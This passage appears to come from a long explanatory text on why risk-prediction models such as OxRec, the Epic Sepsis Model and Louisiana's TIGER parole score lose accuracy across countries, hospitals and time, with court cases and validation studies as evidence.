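The Dutch version leaves out two of the original inputs. One is whether the person has an immigrant background, which the service removed to avoid treating people differently because of their ethnicity. Everyone now receives 30.75% of the weight for immigrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants. This produces the 0.0392 in the Dutch formulas.

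The immigrant weight is negative because immigrants in the Swedish data reoffended somewhat less than others with the same traits. For a prisoner whose other inputs add up to zero, the full weight would give a risk of 51.6% for an immigrant and 55.5% for anyone else. With the input removed, both get 54.3%. This change slightly raised immigrants' scores, though nobody knows whether the Swedish difference holds in the Netherlands.

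The other missing input is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data did not record it, so the formula scores everyone as if they did not have it, and probation officers cannot enter it even when they know about it. This gives people with these illnesses a lower violence score than they would get if it were included. The effect is small with the published weights, since a prisoner who should score 23% gets 22%.

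The neighbourhood score has caused more controversy. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that it could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in the same districts. Fazel and colleagues replied in 2022 that the score has little influence. Each step up a ten-step scale of deprivation multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by 1.03, so people in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods have a rate about 30% higher than those in the least deprived, other things being equal.

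They also argued that if the tool overestimated risk for ethnic minorities, who make up a large part of the Dutch sample, the overall calibration plots would probably show it. This argument is less convincing, because a score that is too high for one group and too low for another can look well calibrated overall. They acknowledged that testing calibration separately by ethnicity would show whether the tool does this. The Inspectorate found that the service had done nothing since 2020 to measure or prevent possible discrimination.

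### The swapped formulas

Besides these problems with the model, the service's software contained three errors, all present since 2018. The most serious error swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. A non-prisoner whose inputs sum to zero should score 43% for any reoffending, but the software gave 54%, which moved that person from medium to high risk. A prisoner with the same sum got 43% instead of 54%. In the 2019 study, very few non-prisoners scored above 50% with the correct formula, so high ratings should have been rare for them.

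The software also treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. Because the two formulas were swapped, these prisoners got the correct one. The weight for drug misuse in the general score was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571. For a prisoner who misuses drugs and whose other inputs add up to zero, this error alone would lower the estimate from 72% to 70%.

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of inputs, roughly 2.9 million in total. It scored each one twice, once as the developers intended and once with the software errors and the two missing inputs.

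| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error when the estimate was too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average error when the estimate was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The violence scores were less affected because the two violence formulas are more alike. When the inputs add up to zero, the formulas give 22% for prisoners and 18% for non-prisoners, both of which count as medium.

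These percentages count combinations of answers, not people. The simulation gave rare combinations the same weight as common ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 43,500 assessments a year were wrong, or in which direction. The swap raised the scores of non-prisoners, who made up 41% of the 2019 sample, and lowered the scores of prisoners who had served at least six months, who made up only 13%. Most of the errors in the simulation were underestimates, but if the service's later clients were similar to the 2019 sample, the swap raised more people's scores than it lowered.

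The Inspectorate did not study how the errors affected the service's advice or courts' decisions. It found that officers' final judgement agreed with OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but officers might have reached many of the same conclusions without the tool. The software showed them the score immediately before asking for their own judgement, and a training podcast compared the reliability of unaided judgement to a coin toss. Some officers said OxRec could be the deciding factor in a doubtful case.

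### The developers' reply and the pause

Seena Fazel, who led the development of OxRec, responded to the findings by saying that his team had adapted the model to Dutch data, that the faults were local, and that the average error was about 1%. The team did adapt the constants, but the relative weights are still the Swedish ones. The swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight were local faults, since the published formulas are correct and the mistakes were in the service's software. The missing inputs were not a local fault, because the developers had already left them out of the version they tested. The Inspectorate expressly gave no opinion on the scientific quality of OxRec itself.

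An average error of about 1% agrees with the Inspectorate's results for violent reoffending, the outcome OxRec's developers mainly set out to predict. For any reoffending, the average errors were about five times as large or more. These larger errors matter because all 97 published court rulings in which the Inspectorate found an OxRec estimate referred to the general score. An average in percentage points also doesn't show how many people are put in the wrong category. A one-point error can change the rating of someone at 50% from medium to high, but it doesn't change the rating of someone at 40%.

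The Inspectorate had told the service about its first findings in July 2025, and the service began to correct the software. In its final report, the Inspectorate recommended fixing all the errors as soon as possible and suspending OxRec if the fixes would take long. It acknowledged the service's warning that a suspension would seriously disrupt the service's work. The service paused its use of OxRec on 12 February 2026.

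### England and Tajikistan

Tests in England and Tajikistan help separate the faults of the Dutch software from the difficulty of moving a model abroad. The English test is the study by Beaudry and colleagues, and *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports the test in Tajikistan. Fazel took part in both, so neither is fully independent of the tool's developers. The table gives results for violent reoffending over one year in Tajikistan and two years elsewhere. The last column shows how much the researchers had to shrink the Swedish weights.

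| Setting | People | Violent reoffending | AUC | Original Swedish estimates | Multiplier on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch prisoners | 9,072 | 16% | 0.68 | Too high | 0.76 |
| Dutch non-prisoners | 6,329 | 11% | 0.68 | Too high | 0.69 |
| England | 1,770 | 43% | 0.71 | Too low | 0.54 |
| Tajikistan | 970 | 15% | 0.70 | Too low | 0.81 |

OxRec ranked people about equally well in all three countries, which is good evidence that its inputs are related to the risk of violence in very different societies. Its probabilities were wrong in every country until the researchers recalibrated the model, and no one could have known in advance whether they would be too high or too low.

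In England, the actual rate of violent reoffending was two to three times what the model predicted. Much of the gap probably comes from how each dataset defined reoffending. The Swedish data counted only convictions, whereas the English data, from the Thames Valley police, also counted people the police suspected of a violent offence. Beaudry and colleagues note that official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar. A score of 40% from the recalibrated English version includes the chance of becoming a suspect without being convicted, so it means something different from a score of 40% in the Netherlands.

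The Tajik result is more surprising because the base rates were close. In Tajikistan, 15% of the prisoners returned to prison for a violent crime within a year, and 12% of the Swedish prisoners had a new violent conviction. The model still predicted too few offences in Tajikistan. A likely reason is that the Tajik prisoners' backgrounds suggested a lower risk. Only 8% had a previous conviction for violence, compared with 53% in Sweden, and 64% had been employed, compared with 25%. Comparing base rates alone would therefore not have revealed the mismatch.

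In Tajikistan the researchers also had to re-estimate the weights for time spent in prison, because adjusting the constants was not enough. More than four fifths of the Tajik prisoners had served at least two years, compared with 4% in Sweden. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that a mass amnesty in October 2019, which released most prisoners before the end of their sentences, changed how time served related to the risk of reoffending.

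### When the data are too old

The age of the data is a separate problem from where they were collected. The Dutch service also uses three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The main one, STATIC-99R, is based on mostly North American data from 1957 to 2007. Its Dutch validation used data from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but did not test calibration. The Inspectorate found no Dutch validation for the other two, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. A STATIC-99R rating of "high" begins at a risk of 19.6%, which would be rated low for general reoffending on OxRec. Officers see the category and the points for each question, but not the percentage.

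A model can become outdated even in the city its data came from. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. They applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who came of age after a long fall in arrests. They call the resulting error "cohort bias."

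A model with a few well-known inputs, such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty, overestimated the younger group's probability of arrest by 89%. When it predicted 40%, only about 21% were arrested. A model with 35 inputs overestimated the probability by 56%. Both models had been well calibrated for the older group. AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for the simpler model but only to 0.71 for the larger one, so checking AUC alone would have missed most of the larger model's error.

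The researchers considered several other explanations. Both models overestimated arrests among Black people, Latinos, and White and other people, so racial bias could not explain the error. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police priorities, made almost no difference. Adding arrests at 17 and 18 as an input, and predicting arrests from 19 on, reduced the overestimates to 67% and 35%. The last result is the most relevant to parole because reoffending tools rely heavily on criminal records.

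Lowering everyone's score would have corrected only part of the error, because the weights of some factors had also changed. Being male and having low self-control predicted arrest about equally well in both groups, but having a single parent or carer was a much stronger predictor in the younger group. Having a carer who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with fewer arrests in the older group and more in the younger one. The riskiest quarter of younger people identified by a model trained on the older group overlapped by only 53%, on average, with the quarter identified by a model trained on the younger group.

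Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, since two models trained on different small samples will differ even if society has not changed. Montana and colleagues showed that different methods trained on the same older group agreed much more, but this does not rule out chance differences between the samples. The evidence that the probabilities were too high is stronger than the evidence that the rankings had changed. The study followed a cross-section of young people, not released prisoners, and the researchers say someone still needs to test whether the bias is similar among people with criminal records.

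If arrests rise, cohort bias will make an old model's scores too low rather than too high. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the differences between cohorts about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing, and either change can reverse. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, had already warned that tools trained on earlier cohorts might be poorly calibrated for later ones.

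Old data can also mislead because the justice system has changed. In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson use the term "zombie predictions" for scores based on data from before a reform. They wrote about bail in the United States, where courts had begun to text defendants reminders and offer other help getting to hearings. Suppose 20% of defendants missed court before a county introduced reminders, and 14% do so now. A tool trained on the older cases will still predict 20%, and judges who trust it may jail people for a risk that the reform has reduced.

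A county could lower every score to match the new rate, but that would be accurate only if reminders reduced everyone's risk of missing court by the same proportion. Reminders are likely to help people who forget their court dates more than people who intend to flee. If the old tool gave both groups the same score, the lowered score would be too high for those who forget and too low for those who intend to flee.

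Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools often, and report that some go more than 15 years without an update. Until 2020, New York City used a tool from 2003 to predict missed court dates. Even frequently updated tools rely on older data, because developers who want to predict reoffending within two years must wait two years to learn the outcomes. The delay has been much longer in the Netherlands, where the constants still used in 2025 to adapt OxRec to the country came from people assessed in 2011 and 2012.

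## Hospital models that lose accuracy at other hospitals

A model can also lose accuracy when another hospital in the same country uses it. Hospitals differ in when staff order tests, which scanners they use and how they code diagnoses. A model trained at one hospital learns these habits along with the signs of disease, and they may mean something different elsewhere. Researchers have documented this most fully for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used to warn staff about sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs.

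### How a model learns a hospital's habits

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. Doctors at the first hospital order a lactate test, which helps detect sepsis, only when they suspect a patient has it. They test 100 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis. The second hospital routinely tests 500 patients on arrival, including 45 of the 50 who develop sepsis.

If a model is trained at the first hospital and its only input is whether a doctor ordered the test, not the result, it will learn a risk of 40% for tested patients and about 1% for everyone else. At the second hospital it will give 500 patients a score of 40%, although only 9% of them develop sepsis. Its AUC will fall from 0.87 to 0.71.

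Images contain similar clues. An early demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. Its neural networks could distinguish NIH images from Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time. Identifying the source was a useful shortcut for detecting pneumonia, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Just ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.86.

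A model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. When Zech and colleagues selected the training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the AUC did not drop significantly on the Indiana images. Pooling data from several hospitals can therefore make a model less accurate at other hospitals if the disease is much more common at one of the hospitals in the training data.

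### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a logistic regression that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Epic developed the model using 405,000 patient encounters. The inputs come from the electronic record and include antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect an infection. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

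The label also depended on what staff did. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, points out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

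Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The study was an external validation, which tests a finished model on people from a place or period that its developers did not use. It defined sepsis by clinical criteria, not by billing codes alone.

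Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. With a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It detected the other 843, so 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it detected had not received antibiotics in time.

The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 reflects both the move to a new hospital and the researchers' changes to the definition of sepsis and its timing. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

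Epic disputed the study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before use. Epic added that the model would probably have helped the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already 67%. The threshold also cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on it. The first version of the model had fixed weights, so choosing a threshold could change when it raised an alert but not how it ranked patients.

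### Accuracy before doctors suspect sepsis

A sepsis warning is most useful if it arrives before staff have recognised the illness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, using scores from three periods of each stay. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

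| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff placed any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions it made after clinicians had acted.

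Part of the decline occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. A model that relies on orders will also tend to vary in accuracy between hospitals, because some staff order tests on a slight suspicion and others wait.

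Epic responded that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* reports that in a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, the warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without more overtreatment. Because the study was randomised, it is stronger evidence of benefit than any AUC. But its alerts went to emergency department pharmacists as well as clinicians, so a hospital without that arrangement might not get the same result.

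The Epic sepsis model performed much worse in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it detected only 15% of cases within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that replaced the regression with a combination of many decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the new version also changed the label to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

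*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Its AUCs fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

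Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Even so, the new version depends less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one did.

The new label still records some of those suspicions. In both studies' version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. The label therefore misses sepsis that nobody treats, and alerts may prompt some of the orders that are later counted as evidence that the alerts were correct.

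The sepsis label may also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about written accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At one of the four health systems, the median alert came two hours before the official onset, which could still be later than these clinicians would have wanted to start treatment.

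### How the base rate changes the value of an alert

Two hospitals can use models with the same sensitivity (1 minus the false negative rate) and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). The share of alerts that are true (the PPV from the COMPAS dispute) can still differ greatly between them, because it also depends on the base rate.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 10% have sepsis, it flags 60 of the 100 with sepsis and 90 of the other 900, so 60 of its 150 alerts (40%) are true. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital where 2% have sepsis, it flags 12 of the 20 with sepsis and 98 of the other 980, so only 12 of its 110 alerts (11%) are true. With so few true alerts, staff at the second hospital may start to ignore them all.

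*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with the revised Epic model in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%, close to the figures in the example. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations, and 14.5% of alerts were true. If 10% of patients had had sepsis, 36% of the same model's alerts would have been true.

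These percentages count each hospitalisation once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, only 4% of alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting each stay once had made the model look more accurate because it left out alerts that patients with sepsis set off long before their illness began. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within hours, which gave the model less time to raise a false alarm about them.

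Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation that muted them for eight hours, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can suppress a later, correct one.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied the first version of the Epic sepsis model in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. But sepsis is usually rarer at those hospitals, which lowers the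 share of alerts that are correct.

The 2026 results from the four health systems show both effects. For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the revised model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
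| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan, but a larger share of its alerts were true because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been true. In Oregon, the high rate of sepsis made up for a lower specificity. The thresholds also differed widely, even though every site had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

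Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

Laboratory speed may also matter. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught from 60% at both hospitals to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

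The AUC also depends on how many easy cases a test includes. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by patients who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A larger share of easy cases may help explain MetroHealth's high AUC, since its median visit lasted about five hours, compared with nearly a day at Michigan.

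A model's AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Two hospitals that use different definitions could therefore report quite different AUCs for equally good predictions.

### Whether a model can be validated once and for all

Van Calster and three co-authors titled their 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The Epic studies give this claim considerable support, as does a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's tools, which found large differences between studies and advised hospitals to tailor models and thresholds. According to TechTarget, Epic replied that most of those studies tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each site.

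As with the Chicago arrest models, a validated model can also become less accurate over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, whose data were collected over a period that ended 11 months later.

Other models have stayed accurate at new hospitals, at least in how they rank patients. The Boston-area hospitals used the revised Epic model without local training, and its AUC per hospitalisation was still 0.86, at the top of the range Epic had reported from its own three test sites (0.83 to 0.86). In a comparison by Edelson (2024), NEWS, a simple British score for detecting deteriorating patients, had an AUC of about 0.83 in American hospitals, compared with 0.81 for Epic's own deterioration index.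 NEWS relies on bedside measurements such as pulse and breathing rate, which depend less on a hospital's habits than the decision to order a test does.

The claim is therefore most convincing for thresholds, probabilities and the number of false alarms, which changed from site to site even when the models still ranked patients well. It does not justify disregarding results from other hospitals. A model that has ranked patients well in several different health systems is a safer choice than one tested only by its developer, but a hospital would still have to test it on its own patients to learn how many cases it will miss and how many alerts staff will have to answer.

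## Facts about the person that the score leaves out

When a hospital or parole board tests a model on its own recent cases, it learns how well the model works for a group. The test can't help someone whose risk depends on a fact the model doesn't use. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and personality to give him a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. His doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. Meehl thought the doctor's news should obviously override the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the hundreds of cases used to build it.

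### When an override should beat the formula

When Meehl was writing, many psychologists distrusted statistics about groups. Gordon Allport had argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Critics of parole scores still object that a tool can predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend, but not which 40. This is true, but someone who has to decide about all 100 will still do better by relying on the 40% figure than by guessing, unless they know something that separates the 40 from the other 60.

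How much they need to know depends on the threshold. Suppose a board releases people whose risk is below 30%, and a prisoner scores 40%, which is odds of 0.67. A new fact changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of reoffenders with the fact / share of non-reoffenders with the fact)

Both shares must come from people with the same score, or the board will count facts twice that the score already reflects. To bring this prisoner's risk below 30%, which is odds of 0.43, a fact has to be at least 1.56 times as common among people who do not reoffend as among those who do. Suppose 60% of people who do not reoffend finished a training course in prison, compared with 45% of those who do. Finishing the course would lower the prisoner's odds to 0.5 and his risk to 33%, so it counts in his favour but should not change the decision. A stroke that leaves a burglar unable to walk should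 change it, because hardly anyone in that condition commits another burglary.

A doctor can confirm a broken leg, and everyone knows how it affects mobility. Officials often override a score on weaker evidence, such as how sorry a prisoner seems at a hearing. If they give every such impression as much weight as a confirmed broken leg, they will replace a moderately accurate forecast with a worse one.

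Experts rarely predict more accurately than formulas. Of 136 studies comparing the two, no more than 5% favoured the experts, according to Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The meta-analysis behind that figure, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did relatively worse when they had interview data, which is a warning for parole boards. But most of these studies compared an expert with a formula, so they provide less evidence about an expert who normally follows the formula and departs from it only in exceptional cases.

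A board can check its overrides by tracking whether the people it made exceptions for reoffend. If it releases 20 prisoners who scored 40%, and chose them no better than at random, about eight will reoffend. If fewer than six do, the exceptions meet the board's 30% standard, although the board would need far more than 20 cases to rule out luck.

### TIGER and parole in Louisiana

Louisiana has made such exceptions impossible for thousands of prisoners. Since August 2024, the state has allowed parole hearings only for prisoners with a low-risk rating from TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a computerised score. ProPublica and Verite News, a New Orleans news outlet, reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were not eligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that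 no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole hearings.

Researchers at Louisiana State University and the state corrections department developed TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant from a 2014 programme to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the aim was to find the people at highest risk and give them addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

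TIGER may well predict better than earlier tools. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that the researchers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons, and that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for an older tool with 13 questions. The article does not define accuracy. If it means the share of correct forecasts, the older tool was only slightly better than forecasting that nobody would return to prison. That forecast would have been right 53% to 58% of the time, since between 42% and 47% of parolees returned within five years.

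The state began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018, and its creators did not object at the time. The LSU article presents it as a success. Nordyke himself had used a low score in 2016 to help win parole for Andrew Hundley, who had been in prison for murder since he was 15. So the claim that TIGER was never meant for parole is only partly right. But until 2024, board members could decide how much weight to give it. Some refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, while Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, said he cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished.

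Most of TIGER's inputs are facts that a prisoner can't change: the crimes, age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Some of them also reflect bias in past policing. None of them covers what the person has done in prison to rehabilitate themselves.

This matters more now that the state uses the score for a different purpose. When prison staff use TIGER to assign help, a prisoner it wrongly rates as high risk gets counselling he doesn't need. Under the 2024 law, a prisoner it wrongly rates as moderate risk loses the chance of parole, so a threshold that suits assigning counselling is probably too low for deciding who gets a hearing. A tool for assigning rehabilitation can also reasonably rely on a person's past, because the rehabilitation hasn't happened yet, but a parole tool with the same inputs leaves out the change that the programmes are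 supposed to bring about.

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when the state cancelled his parole hearing two months before it was due. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had once violated his parole from a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

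Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, including two parole revocations. He went before the board in 2021, while serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun. The warden praised his work on his addiction. A board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, working full time as a truck driver, and had not violated his parole.

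Allen's success doesn't prove that his score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 people with a moderate rating reoffend, 60 do not, and Allen could be one of the 60. Alexander's case is the stronger objection to the law. His blindness and disability come close to a "broken leg" case, since they would make many crimes almost impossible for him, although they would do less to stop him from using drugs or missing a curfew. A board might have decided that he was still too great a risk, but under the new law, nobody with the power to release him may consider the question.

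### How much of the fall in parole the score explains

Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned on restricting parole, supported the law, saying that early release was an insult to victims and blaming violent crime on lenient sentences and failed rehabilitation programmes. State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. The reporters point out that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That weakens McMath's argument but does not refute it, because the number of cases heard doesn't show how many petitions were waiting.

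A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News compared the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled, as a share of hearings | 48% | 26% |

TIGER can directly reduce only the number of hearings. If anything, it should have raised the share of hearings that end in parole, because everyone who now qualifies for one has a low-risk rating. That share instead fell by almost half, which suggests other causes. The 2024 changes require a unanimous vote in every case, whereas a majority was often enough before. Landry has appointed five of the seven board members, and two of them voted for parole in only about 21% of cases. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, also says that cases are harder because people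 convicted of violent and sexual crimes now make up more of the prison population.

It is uncertain how much of the fall in hearings the score caused. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. Hearings fell from an average of 74 a month to 30. Cancellations would explain about a third of that drop, but the count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date because of their score. The drop also had other causes. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and hearings were already declining as the board worked through the people whom a 2017 reform had made eligible. The state has also abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024, but few of those people would have been eligible yet.

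The state's figures suggest that earlier boards were not choosing badly. In its 2023 report, 22.2% of people released on parole had reoffended within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who had served their full sentences. This difference doesn't show that parole itself reduces reoffending, because the boards picked the people who seemed safest, though supervision may also have helped. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the view that the boards needed a score to avoid releasing the wrong people.

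### nH Predict and care after hospital

Nobody disputes that the score in Louisiana decides who can have a hearing, but the main dispute in the lawsuit over nH Predict is whether the software decides anything. nH Predict estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

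Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients, and that UnitedHealth stops paying when the predicted stay is over. It also alleges that the company told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined or fired those who didn't.

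Gene Lokken, the first patient named, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, he spent a month without physical activity while the bones healed, and his doctor cleared him for physical therapy in late June. UnitedHealth stopped paying on 20 July, after about two and a half weeks of therapy, although the therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced mobility. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. If the tool used only his age, diagnosis and general condition, it could not have accounted for the month of inactivity, which would have left him weaker than a patient who started therapy at once. No court has yet found that the tool influenced the decision.

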